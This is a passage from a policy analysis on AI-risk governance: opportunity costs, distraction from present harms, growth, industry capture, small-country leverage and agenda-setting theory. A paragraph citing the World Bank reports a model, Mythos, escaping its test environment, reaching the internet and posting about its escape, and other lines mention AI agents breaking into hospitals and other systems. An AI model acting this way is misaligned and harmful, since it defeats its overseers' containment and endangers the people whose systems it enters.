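However, money spent on AI risk often would not otherwise have gone to the best alternative. Cheap ways of saving lives run out as a country funds them, so a rich country usually has to pay far more than $2,900 to prevent another death. And a minister who assigns a post to AI risk may be giving up a website redesign rather than a blood-pressure clinic. The opportunity-cost premise is therefore easier to defend in a rich country than in a poor one, and for half a post than for a national programme. Before deciding, an official should find out what the money would otherwise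 pay for.

### Attention to present harms

Extreme AI risk also competes for government attention with harms that AI already causes. Criminals use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images, although *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) notes that there is limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are. Ashby's *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy* adds biased facial recognition, which can lead police to the wrong person, and surveillance by authoritarian governments.

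Many critics think talk of catastrophe draws officials' attention away from these problems. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, points out that neither a 2016 US government document nor a 2021 European Commission document listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. By September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was using the language of existential risk and praising American companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

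The critics include legislators and academics as well as campaigners. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers, though the Lords accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. El Louadi (2025), of the University of Tunis, makes a similar complaint in *Humanity in the Age of AI*.

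Von der Leyen's change of position fits Kayser-Bril's account, but it could have had other causes, and the AI Act still became law. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds a similar weakness in the claim that talk of catastrophe fuels hype and investment. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have produced both the investment and the fear. The paper does accept that executives could distract from current harms when they resist regulation and promote self-regulation.

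The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. It reports three preregistered online experiments, run with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

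The researchers then asked people to rate what AI could cause, how likely it was and how much it would matter. Compared with the control group, the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings as follows:

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not reported | +0.12 |
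| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*Statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

If catastrophe headlines distracted people, the figures in the last three rows should be negative, but only one is. That drop of 0.42 points narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. There may be a small effect that the experiments could not confirm, particularly among Britons, whom the third experiment left out. But participants in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

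These results are much weaker evidence about ministers. A member of the public can worry more about extinction without worrying less about fraud, but a minister's time is limited, and hours spent on one are unavailable for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

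*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. The finding is useful to campaigners, but the subjects were again members of the public, so it does not show how officials would respond.

The closest evidence on officials comes from the reports of 18 American state AI committees. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 61 per cent mentioned discrimination and toxic content, while 13 per cent mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. None discussed AI pursuing its own goals. At least in those states, concern about extreme risk had not displaced concern about discrimination. But the committees published between 2020 and 2025, and Emirates 24/7's *Silicon Valley AI founders back Trump's self-policing AI safety plan* reports that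 existential risk, rather than current harms, was at the centre of the American debate in September 2026.

Governments can also set aside both present harms and extinction risk in favor of growth. On the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump repealed an order by his predecessor that aimed partly to protect consumers, workers and national security from AI. He did so because he wanted faster growth, not because concern about extinction had displaced consumer protection.

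The objection that work on extreme AI risk distracts from present harms is weak as a claim about public opinion, and it remains unproven for ministries. No one has yet tested it by tracking staff, hearings and enforcement on fraud or discrimination in governments that took up extreme risk and comparing them with similar governments that did not. Distraction is most plausible in the smallest ministries, where one person may have to cover both extreme risk and present harms.

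### Growth and the cost of rules

Trump promised in September 2026 that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have also played down fears of runaway AI. The international AI summits have shifted somewhat towards growth too. The World Bank thinks developing countries have more to gain from AI than to lose.

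On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary code. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and report to an independent committee of the board, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reported that they need not publish the audits and face no penalties. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told reporters the code was "no substitute for hard law".

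The case for putting growth first rests on saving lives as well as on profits. If AI speeds up medicine, delaying it means that some people will die who could have been saved. Officials should weigh those deaths alongside the ones AI might cause. Jones found in earlier work that people might reasonably accept quite a large one-time risk of extinction to get AI that reduced mortality.

Opponents of AI rules are more confident about the costs than the evidence justifies. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17 per cent to development costs. Both figures are upper limits, and neither measures lost growth. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) shows that the 17 per cent figure comes from a 2021 study, so it was a forecast about a draft law.

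A fixed cost is also a heavier burden on small companies than on large ones. €400,000 is 0.4 per cent of the budget for a developer spending €100 million on a model, but 20 per cent for a start-up with a €2 million product. The growth objection is therefore strong against broad rules that cover every small developer and fairly weak against rules that apply only to frontier AI. Legislators can also write exemptions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites American workplace-safety rules that partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs.

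*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British AI regulation, adds that competition may leave most of AI's economic value with its users instead of its developers. In that case, a rule that reduces a developer's profit would cost the wider economy little, but one that keeps a product off the market for a year would cost more because users would lose too.

Supporters of regulation reply that people will use AI more if they trust it. Most Americans in a survey cited by *The guarded engagement loop* had little trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, and respondents thought transparency would help most. But people often use things they distrust. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* reports an experiment with 993 respondents in which information about long-term harm to mathematical skills made people much more pessimistic about unrestricted AI tools but left their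 demand for the tools virtually unchanged. The information did increase their support for restrictions on everyone. *Data concerns undermine AI applications for climate* also offers only mixed evidence that privacy worries keep people from using AI applications.

The reply is more convincing for security than for trust, and for organisations than for consumers. A hospital that loses its records to an AI agent will probably be slower to buy another AI product. Even David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar and a fierce critic of new rules, wrote that after the attack on Hugging Face it was good business for AI companies to give up some raw power for reliability. He took this as a reason to leave the matter to the market, but his argument is less convincing because the companies' customers are not the only people at risk.

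### Warnings from companies that sell AI

Sacks was answering Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called that month for the leading companies to slow down together. OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed. Sacks told them to go ahead without waiting for anyone's permission. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote that if they demanded their preferred rules first, it would look like "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the officials or rules that are supposed to restrain it.

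Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a partisan opinion piece, argues that large companies can absorb the cost of an audit more easily than start-ups can. It says that Amodei asked for audits but did not mention product liability, which would cost companies more if their products did more harm. It also says that investors in Anthropic fund groups that campaign for regulation. Kayser-Bril instead suspects that AI companies want to escape regulation. In his account, they saw laws such as the AI Act as a threat to their profits, and pointed to future risks to make present ones seem smaller and to argue that only they could control their systems.

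AI companies' warnings may be true even if the companies stand to gain from them. But officials should give less weight to a company's word and more to scientists who don't sell AI and to incidents that outsiders can check.

They can also look at what companies do when safety costs them something. The objection is more plausible if companies back rules that mainly burden smaller rivals, oppose liability for their own products or lobby privately against what they request in public. It is less plausible if they accept costs that their competitors avoid, or back exemptions for small developers.

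The record so far is mixed. The day before the White House meeting, OpenAI said it was holding back the model Astra 6.1 because it had failed internal safety standards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). Delay costs money, though releasing an unsafe model could have cost more. Anthropic also warned of existential risk in the prospectus for its share offering, but this is weak evidence of sincerity, since companies list risks there partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

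Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, would have let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have overridden some state laws, The Next Web reported. A company trying to shut out rivals would probably have asked for rules that were harder to meet, but one that wanted to look responsible while keeping regulation light might have written much the same bill. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft did not include everything the company wanted to see in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026), who wants stronger rules, called it a very bad sign that the company had offered such terms at all.

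The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Trump asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". His complaint is hard to reconcile with Sacks's, because rules that would bankrupt Anthropic are unlikely to protect its lead.

Suspicion of the companies can also be a reason to regulate them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting Amodei set the pace while his company leads the race and prepares to sell shares, but he wants regulation to change the incentives. By that standard, the voluntary White House accord is worse than a law. In *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report that Trump said the companies would be "policing each other" and that Elon Musk, who signed the accord, compared it to "grading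 each other's homework".

### Shared measures and real choices

Ashby argues that governments should deal with near-term and existential risks together instead of treating limited resources as a reason to pick one. This is good advice for several measures.

Incident reporting is probably the cheapest option. A single legal duty to report could cover both a fraudster who uses a cloned voice to empty a customer's bank account and an AI agent that breaks into a hospital. It would supply some of the missing data on fraud, and with it Australia might not have had to wait three months to learn about the Medicare breach. PYMNTS reported that some of the organisations AI models broke into during the summer never noticed, so the duty would have to fall on developers as well as victims.

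Cyber defence can also protect against AI-driven attacks whether a criminal gang or an escaped AI agent is behind them. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October 2026 to show how they would defend themselves against such attacks. The same defences would not protect against a biological virus designed with AI.

Independent testing could combine some of the work of addressing present harms and future risks. An evaluator with a legal right to examine a model could check both whether it produces sexual images of real people and whether it helps users to hack, so the government would have to secure access only once. But testing for bias and testing for help with biological weapons require different specialists, so time spent on one can't replace time spent on the other.

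Other measures involve trade-offs between these goals. An international slowdown might reduce the risk of losing control of future systems, but it would not help victims of fraud committed with existing models, and it could delay useful medicines. Restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would make it harder for criminals to remove safeguards. But it would also take away the models that researchers and poorer governments can most easily inspect and adapt, and reduce the competition that market leaders face.

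Measures against extreme risk sometimes make present harms worse. For example, a government could require AI companies to identify every user and keep their conversations for years, in order to catch anyone planning a biological attack. In a country whose police already spy on journalists, this requirement might be more dangerous than the threat it was meant to prevent.

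## Why a country that builds no frontier AI might act

Most governments have no frontier AI developer to regulate, and a law passed in Uganda has little effect on companies in the United States and China. Such a government may still have reason to act on AI risk, but it needs to know whether it is trying to protect itself or to change what developers in other countries build.

A country's exposure to an AI risk is how much harm it would suffer if the risk came about. Its leverage is how much its own action can change the size of that risk. A country with badly defended hospital networks is highly exposed to AI-assisted hacking, whether or not it can influence anyone who builds AI. This exposure is a reason to prepare at home, for instance by backing up records and training staff. A country with leverage has reason to try to reduce the risk through treaties, conditions on data centres or bargaining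 with companies.

A country's leverage over AI need not match its exposure to the risks. The Netherlands has more leverage than its size suggests because it is home to ASML, whose machines make advanced chips. Sierra Leone has hardly any leverage, but an engineered virus would still reach it.

The break-even formula multiplies a country's exposure by its leverage over a worldwide risk. Exposure sets the size of the loss, and leverage sets the share of the risk that the country's programme can remove. Even enormous exposure therefore cannot justify a programme that does not reduce the risk.

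### Six harms and the weaknesses behind them

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) wrote *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They argue mainly that these countries are exposed to the effects of highly capable AI. Their "Global South" covers more than 130 countries, but not China or Singapore. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that match or beat people at economically valuable work, which they expected within five to ten years.

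They describe six harms and link most of them to weaknesses that many of these countries already have:

| Harm | Weakness that makes it worse |
|---|---|
| Economic loss | Reliance on cheap labour and exports |
| More damaging armed conflict | Frequent wars, which foreign powers often help to arm |
| Lasting authoritarianism | Histories of repression, weak courts, underfunded civil society |
| Manipulation | High trust in technology and lower levels of education |
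| Cultural subordination | Long-standing Western dominance, which the training data repeats |
| Mass death from misaligned AI | None particular to these countries |

The last row differs from the others because an AI system that killed a large part of humanity would presumably threaten rich and poor countries alike. Kenya would be no more exposed than Canada, although Abungu and colleagues reasonably say that such deaths would be especially unjust in countries that neither built the technology nor gained much from it.

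The risk of authoritarianism is also an awkward argument to make, because the government that would have to act may be the threat to its citizens. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import AI surveillance technology after unrest at home. The argument will not persuade a president who wants to watch the opposition, so it is better suited to legislators, judges and foreign donors.

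The claim that AI could worsen armed conflict is easier to test step by step. For AI to make wars in poorer countries worse, it has to make weapons cheaper or more effective, armed groups have to get those weapons, and the groups then have to do more damage than they otherwise would have.

The first step has good support, since armies already use AI to select targets and fly drones. The second doesn't require militias to train frontier models, which none can do, because they can get weapons in other ways. Foreign governments already arm factions in other countries' wars, and Abungu and colleagues point to accusations that Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have supplied drones and weapons to the two sides in Sudan. Groups can also smuggle weapons or adapt commercial drones, which get cheaper every year.

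The third step is less certain. Abungu and colleagues expect more attacks because attackers would risk fewer of their own soldiers and would be harder to identify. But a weapon that aims better might kill fewer bystanders, and a government may get it before the rebels do. Nobody has a good estimate of the net effect. The argument is strong enough to concern a defence ministry that is fighting an insurgency, but a country at peace has much less reason to worry.

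The economic argument is that AI would first take over office work that rich countries send abroad, and companies would bring that work home. Robots would later take over factory work, which would also return to rich countries. The countries that build AI would keep most of the gains, and other countries would fall behind.

AI may already be reducing demand for some workers in developing countries. The World Bank reports that jobs outsourced to these countries through one large freelance platform fell by 39 per cent in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. In India, employers advertised fewer of the white-collar jobs most open to automation, and beginners were affected most. But other studies found no measurable change in outsourcing, and some suggest it could grow because AI makes workers abroad more productive.

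The World Bank's most optimistic scenario for the 2020s would support Abungu and colleagues' claim about falling behind as it applies to the gap between countries, but not as it applies to living standards. In that scenario, AI raises potential growth from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent in developing ones. Both become richer faster, but developing countries catch up more slowly because their lead in growth shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. The scenario covers only this decade, though, so it is a weak test of claims about the much more capable systems Abungu and colleagues had in mind.

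Even if every step of the economic argument holds, an office for AI risk could do little about a closed call centre. That problem belongs mostly to the education and finance ministries.

### More to gain and less to fear

The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, draws nearly the opposite conclusion in his foreword to the report. He writes that developing economies generally have "more to gain—and less to fear" from AI than richer ones, and that they should leave it to the rich world to agonise over whether AI will doom humanity.

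His case starts with jobs. Generative AI could automate about 4.5 per cent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, against 14.2 per cent in high-income countries, because poorer countries have fewer office jobs. (The foreword gives higher figures, under a tenth and over a third, but the ratio is about the same.) In low- and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90 per cent of people work in businesses with fewer than ten workers, many of them farms, shops and food stalls. The benefits are spread more evenly. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that AI could make 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing economies meaningfully more productive, close to the 18.7 per cent in high-income countries.

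AI is also most helpful where experts are scarce. In Ghana, Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message on basic phones, produced nearly a full year of learning for about $5 a student. AI weather forecasts saved some farmers in the Indian state of Telangana as much as $560 each. In Bangladesh, AI imaging let clinics screen nearly 40 per cent more patients a day for diabetic eye disease. None of these projects required the country to build a large model or a data centre.

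Gill thinks waiting is the real danger. Britain was about four times richer per person than India when the Industrial Revolution began, and ten times richer by the end of the twentieth century. The poorest countries could easily miss out again with AI. By April 2025, only 0.7 per cent of internet users in low-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with nearly 25 per cent in high-income countries. An education minister in Sub-Saharan Africa could reasonably regard a seminar on superintelligence as an insult when nearly a third of the region's rural schools have no reliable electricity and almost nine in ten of its 10-year-olds cannot read a simple text.

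This is a strong case against spending much on extreme AI risk, but a weaker one against spending on AI risk in general, because most of the benefits Gill describes do not depend on ignoring the dangers. A government can pay for Rori and also back up its hospital records. The two compete for the time of the same few officials but do not otherwise conflict.

Low use of AI, at 0.7 per cent, also protects poor countries less than it seems to. Where few people use chatbots, few will get bad medical advice from one, but a hacker can use AI to break into a hospital's computers even if none of its doctors has ever used ChatGPT. The figure is 20 months old, and the World Bank itself finds that AI is spreading faster than electricity or the internet did.

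The rest of the World Bank's report expresses more concern about AI than its foreword does. It describes how Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, got out of its test environment, reached the internet and posted details of its escape online. It also describes how hackers used Anthropic's Claude against Mexican government agencies in December 2025 and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

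The World Bank considers developing countries especially vulnerable to such attacks because they often lack the people to detect and stop them. High-income countries have more than 500 computer security response teams, while only six low-income countries have one that belongs to the international forum for such teams. Even before attackers had these tools, a ransomware attack in 2022 forced Costa Rica to declare a national emergency.

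In its chapter on regulation, the World Bank recommends a precautionary approach, with safeguards in place before AI is widely used. It reasons that harm can spread quickly while benefits take time, and that governments struggle to win back public trust. Its proposals are fairly modest. It says governments should start with voluntary industry standards, apply existing laws where those standards fall short, and attach conditions to the AI they buy.

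The World Bank and Abungu and colleagues agree more than the foreword suggests. Both think that poorer countries are exposed to AI misuse and malfunction, and that their governments should respond. They differ over extreme AI risk, but the World Bank does not argue that poor countries would escape it, and declines to predict how far AI will advance. Gill's advice to leave extreme risk to rich countries makes most sense as a claim that Ghana could do very little to prevent a catastrophe, though it would suffer with everyone else.

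### Safety as a condition of development

Wiaterek and Perlo (2025), in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, argue that governments do not have to choose between safety and growth. ("Global Majority" refers to roughly the same countries as "Global South".) They call safety and security prerequisites for development. A country with trained staff and suitable laws is better prepared to build a lasting AI industry. People use AI more if they trust it, and their trust depends on safeguards that suit local conditions. A government that has set its own safety priorities also depends less on foreign suppliers.

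"Prerequisite" is too strong a word for trust, since people in developing countries already trust AI more than people in rich countries do, according to the World Bank. Too much trust may be the bigger problem, if a government puts a faulty system in charge of something important and nobody checks it. This happened in the Netherlands, a rich country with strong courts, where false AI-driven accusations of child-benefits fraud affected 26,000 parents and led the government to resign.

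The point about staff and laws has better support. In a World Bank survey of senior officials in 58 economies, about 43 per cent of those in low- and lower-middle-income economies named the lack of policies, frameworks and standards as a key constraint on their government's use of AI. A ministry without these may buy no AI at all, or may buy a tool that doesn't work. In Nigeria, a medical AI tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests.

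One person who can test such a tool before the health ministry pays for it could therefore serve both safety and development. Wiaterek and Perlo recommend this sort of work, such as measuring how safe models are in local languages, and advise against copying what safety researchers elsewhere already do. Their argument is a good reason for a poor country to hire that person, but a much weaker reason to hire someone to study loss of control.

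### What bystanders can change

Abungu and colleagues concede that domestic measures against highly capable AI "may have limited usefulness", because people can use a virtual private network to disguise their location and reach a model their government has blocked. They also wrote that, to their knowledge, no regulator in the Global South had yet investigated the use of AI in its society. They were probably too pessimistic, since the World Bank notes that Senegal's data protection commission refused in 2023 to let a company monitor its employees with facial recognition. Still, a local employer is much easier to stop than a frontier developer. Abungu and colleagues therefore urge governments to appoint expert study groups, put highly capable AI into national policy and form coalitions to press companies and Western governments while the technology is still in development.

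In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) challenge the assumption that Global South countries can play only a marginal part in preventing an AI catastrophe. They see four ways in which countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil, along with certain coalitions, could matter.

The first is through data centres. Training advanced AI takes huge amounts of computing power, and a country that hosts the machines can set conditions on their use. The World Bank reports that developing countries now attract about 40 per cent of new foreign investment projects in data centres, but computing power is still concentrated in the United States and China. Hosting may give India some leverage, though it gives Sierra Leone none, and a company that dislikes one country's conditions can go to another.

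Labour is the second possible source of leverage. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and many of these raters live in the Global South. In principle, their governments could regulate the work. However, Kenyans who labelled data for frontier models in 2023 earned as little as $1.32 to $2 an hour, and companies can easily move the work because it needs little equipment. If Kenya alone imposed conditions, it would be more likely to lose the jobs than to change the models.

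The third argument concerns open models. Someone in India or Brazil could download a powerful model and retrain it into a more dangerous one, and local law might prevent this. The argument depends on leading developers continuing to release such models, but the World Bank finds that the open share of notable new models has fallen steadily since 2020. At best, such a law would keep the world as safe as it is now, by stopping the release of a dangerous model that could make every country less safe.

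International rules are the most promising of the four. Developing countries have influenced global agreements before, partly through how they framed the issues. In climate talks they argued that moving to low-carbon energy would hold back their growth, and in disputes over drug patents they argued that public health mattered more than intellectual property. But the same influence could make AI risk worse. The three authors ask what would happen if Global South countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. Governments persuaded by Gill's foreword might well oppose an international slowdown.

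Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* makes a related argument to rich countries. Her main reason for inviting countries in the Global South early is that AI capabilities spread, so rules that cover only today's developers will eventually fail if other countries do not join. For example, one country that allowed the publication of software for designing biological weapons could endanger everyone. Countries shut out at the start may also refuse to join later, or side with a rival group. She thinks exclusion helped cause the failure of the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement.

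She also sets out the case for a small club. Fewer countries reach agreement faster, and for now a handful host the companies that create most of the risk. Other governments can join later, as more than 130 did with a plan for a global minimum tax that began in the OECD and the G20. Her arguments are a good reason for a summit's hosts to invite Uganda, but a weaker one for Uganda to send one of its few specialists.

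The small-club argument leads to a free-rider reply. Safer frontier AI would protect every country, including those that paid nothing towards it. Uganda's finance ministry therefore does better to keep its money, whether or not the United States and China agree to slow down. If they agree, Uganda benefits without paying. If they don't, its contribution would almost certainly not have changed their minds.

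For worldwide risks, this reply is hard to dispute if a country considers only its own interests. But a free rider gets only what others choose to provide. Washington and Beijing could agree on measures that prevent an AI takeover without deciding who compensates an African bank for a break-in or checking whether a model's safeguards work in Luganda. Countries that want these protections have to ask for them.

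### When the effect is one part in ten thousand

The break-even example illustrates the free-rider reply. Suppose the same country of 10 million people spends its $10 million a year on influencing how the world handles AI, and this cuts the risk by 0.01 per cent.

Even if the catastrophe were otherwise certain to happen that year, the programme would prevent an expected ten of the 100,000 deaths at home. The government values each death prevented at $1 million, so the benefit would be $10 million, which only equals the programme's cost. At any lower yearly probability, the programme would cost more than its benefit at home, so no forecast can justify it on national grounds.

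The same government could spend its money differently. These figures are invented, like those in the original example, but they show what matters:

| What the government pays for | Its yearly cost | Effect | Break-even yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influencing the global risk alone | $10 million | Cuts the global risk by 0.01% | 100% |
| Protection at home | $10 million | Cuts the country's own deaths by 1% | 1% |
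| Diplomacy shared equally among 20 such countries | $0.5 million | Cuts the global risk by 0.01% | 5% |
| Safety conditions in contracts it is signing anyway | $0.1 million | Cuts the country's own deaths by 0.01% | 1% |

Protection at home does well because it doesn't depend on anyone abroad changing what they do. A ministry can buy generators in case an attack brings down the power grid, or train clinics to spot an unfamiliar disease. Neither would help much against an AI takeover, so the 1 per cent figure applies only to catastrophes that a prepared country could partly withstand.

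Such protection also saves money in years without a catastrophe. If the $10 million programme prevents $9 million of routine hacking losses each year, the benefit of preventing a catastrophe has to justify only the remaining $1 million, and the break-even probability drops from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

Sharing the cost of diplomacy can give each country a reason to stay out. Suppose the other 19 countries would go ahead without the twentieth and lose only a twentieth of their effect. By staying out, the twentieth saves $500,000 and gives up protection worth $500,000 if the catastrophe is certain, and less if it isn't. Its break-even probability is back at 100 per cent, and the other 19 can all make the same calculation. Pooling solves the problem only if each country's membership makes a substantial difference, for instance because the others will join only if it does, or because the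 group needs its vote. Regional organisations have an advantage because their members already pay for them. Wiaterek and Perlo suggest that the African AI Council and similar bodies could pool scientific talent and speak for their members on potentially catastrophic risks.

The programme in the first row of the table is also much better value if a rich country or a foundation pays for it. A catastrophe that killed 1 per cent of the world's 8 billion people would kill 80 million. If its yearly probability is 1 per cent, cutting the risk by 0.01 per cent saves an expected 80 lives a year worldwide, at $125,000 each. On average, only 0.1 of those lives is in the country that runs the programme. That country's health ministry can save lives far more cheaply, but many rich governments spend more than $125,000 to prevent a death. If the 0.01 per cent is realistic, which is a large assumption, a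 rich country or a foundation should consider paying for poorer countries' negotiators.

Economists often tie the value of a life to income, which raises an ethical problem. Jones valued an American life at 180 years of consumption, or about $10 million. The same ratio gives only $180,000 in a country where the average person consumes $1,000 a year. A programme that saved the same number of people would look 56 times as valuable in the United States.

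The low value placed on a life is defensible within a poor country's own budget, because the government has little money and clinics could save many lives with it. But an international fund that used the same figures to choose between countries would nearly always protect the rich first. It can avoid this by comparing deaths prevented per dollar, without putting a price on a life. Courts face a similar problem. If damages depend on the victim's lost earnings, a company pays less for killing a Ugandan than for killing an American, so it has less reason to be careful in Uganda.

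### Mottley's two demands

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, has demanded that a company pay if its AI agent hacks a Barbadian bank, and that whoever buys a model be able to switch it off.

Barbados is a high-income country, but it builds no frontier AI and has only about 280,000 people. If it ran the $10 million programme in the first row of the table, it would avoid at most $280,000 in losses a year, even if the catastrophe were certain. Mottley's demands make more sense because both reduce her country's exposure and neither needs such a large budget.

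Demanding payment could be worthwhile even if hacks are rare. Suppose Barbados spends $200,000 a year on lawyers and investigators, a serious hack would cost it $20 million, and it would recover half of that on average. The spending then pays for itself if the chance of such a hack is above 2 per cent a year.

Recovering half may be optimistic, though. Barbados would first have to discover the hack and identify whose agent did it, which could take months, as with the Medicare breach. It would then need a law that makes the laboratory liable to people who never bought anything from it, because a clause in a purchase contract would not cover them.

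Barbados would then have to collect the money. Italy's data protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI €20 million for unlawfully processing people's data, and the World Bank reports that the fine remains unenforced. Barbados has less leverage than Italy. It might do better to require companies to deposit money or prove they are insured before they sell there, although this would not cover a laboratory that sells nothing in Barbados.

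A $20 million bill would be small for a company worth hundreds of billions, so the rule would do little by itself to make laboratories more careful. If a hundred countries adopted it, the combined bills might be large enough to affect how laboratories behave.

The off switch is easier to get because the buyer can write it into the contract. A bank that uses a model over the internet can already cut the connection, but it may not be able to carry on without the model. The World Bank advises governments to avoid depending on one supplier and to insist on contracts that let them move their data to another. With an agent, the buyer also has to be able to cancel the agent's passwords and stop any tasks it has started. These measures would not stop someone else's agent from attacking the bank, or give Barbados any control over the same model elsewhere.

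Companies might refuse such terms from a customer as small as Barbados. The Philippines had more success in January 2026, when it blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of others without their consent. xAI strengthened its safeguards, and the government lifted the ban five days later. But the Philippines has more than 100 million people, and Barbados cannot threaten companies with the loss of a market that large.

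Barbados could join its Caribbean neighbours in negotiating with AI suppliers, or copy terms that a larger buyer has already set. Since 2025, for example, US federal guidance has required continuous impact assessments, human oversight and a way to appeal when agencies buy AI that affects people's rights or safety. A supplier that meets those terms for the US government can meet them for Barbados at little extra cost. Barbados can also make its banks practise working for a day with the AI model switched off, without any company's consent.

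## How AI risk reached national and international agendas

Mottley made her two demands on 23 November 2026 in Bridgetown, at an AI safety summit that Barbados co-hosted with the United Nations. Nine months earlier, a government summit in New Delhi had focused mainly on what AI could do for development. Between the two summits, AI agents had broken into other people's computer systems, the heads of the leading AI companies had asked for slower progress, and dozens of governments had signed declarations about controlling frontier AI. Political scientists have two well-known accounts of how an issue can rise on the political agenda this fast.

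### Two accounts of sudden attention

John Kingdon studied why some subjects get onto an agenda and others don't. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that three processes, which he called streams, run largely separately.

In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem that government should deal with. A rising death rate or complaints about an existing programme can lead them to this view, as can a focusing event, which is a sudden, visible event that draws their attention. In the policy stream, specialists work for years on proposals, often before anyone senior is interested. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of minister, lobbying and the public mood.

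The streams usually do not meet. A disaster or a new government can open a "policy window", a short period in which they might. Someone, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, then has to attach a proposal to the problem and persuade politicians to support it before they lose interest. If a hospital network goes down, an official who already has a draft law on incident reporting can take it to the minister that week. If drafting only starts then, the minister will probably have turned to other issues by the time it is finished.

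Kingdon did not think focusing events usually put a subject on the agenda by themselves. They tend to strengthen a worry people already had, or to happen in a series.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that most policies hardly change for years and then change a great deal at once. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, after a theory of evolution, and explained it by the scarcity of attention. A government's leaders can deal with only a few subjects at a time, so they leave the rest to small groups of officials and companies who share a favourable view of their work. For about two decades American politicians left civilian nuclear power to people who thought it was cheap and clean. Then critics persuaded the public that it was dangerous. Courts, regulators and local governments took up the issue, each encouraged by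 the others, and companies stopped ordering reactors.

Kingdon would expect governments to adopt proposals that existed before the event and had identifiable advocates, and to let an opportunity pass when nobody has a proposal ready. Baumgartner and Jones would expect officials to react too little for a long time, then several institutions to take up the subject together, and the bodies created in that period to outlast the excitement. Both accounts allow for a sudden jump in attention, so a jump alone is not evidence for one over the other.

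### From Bletchley to New Delhi

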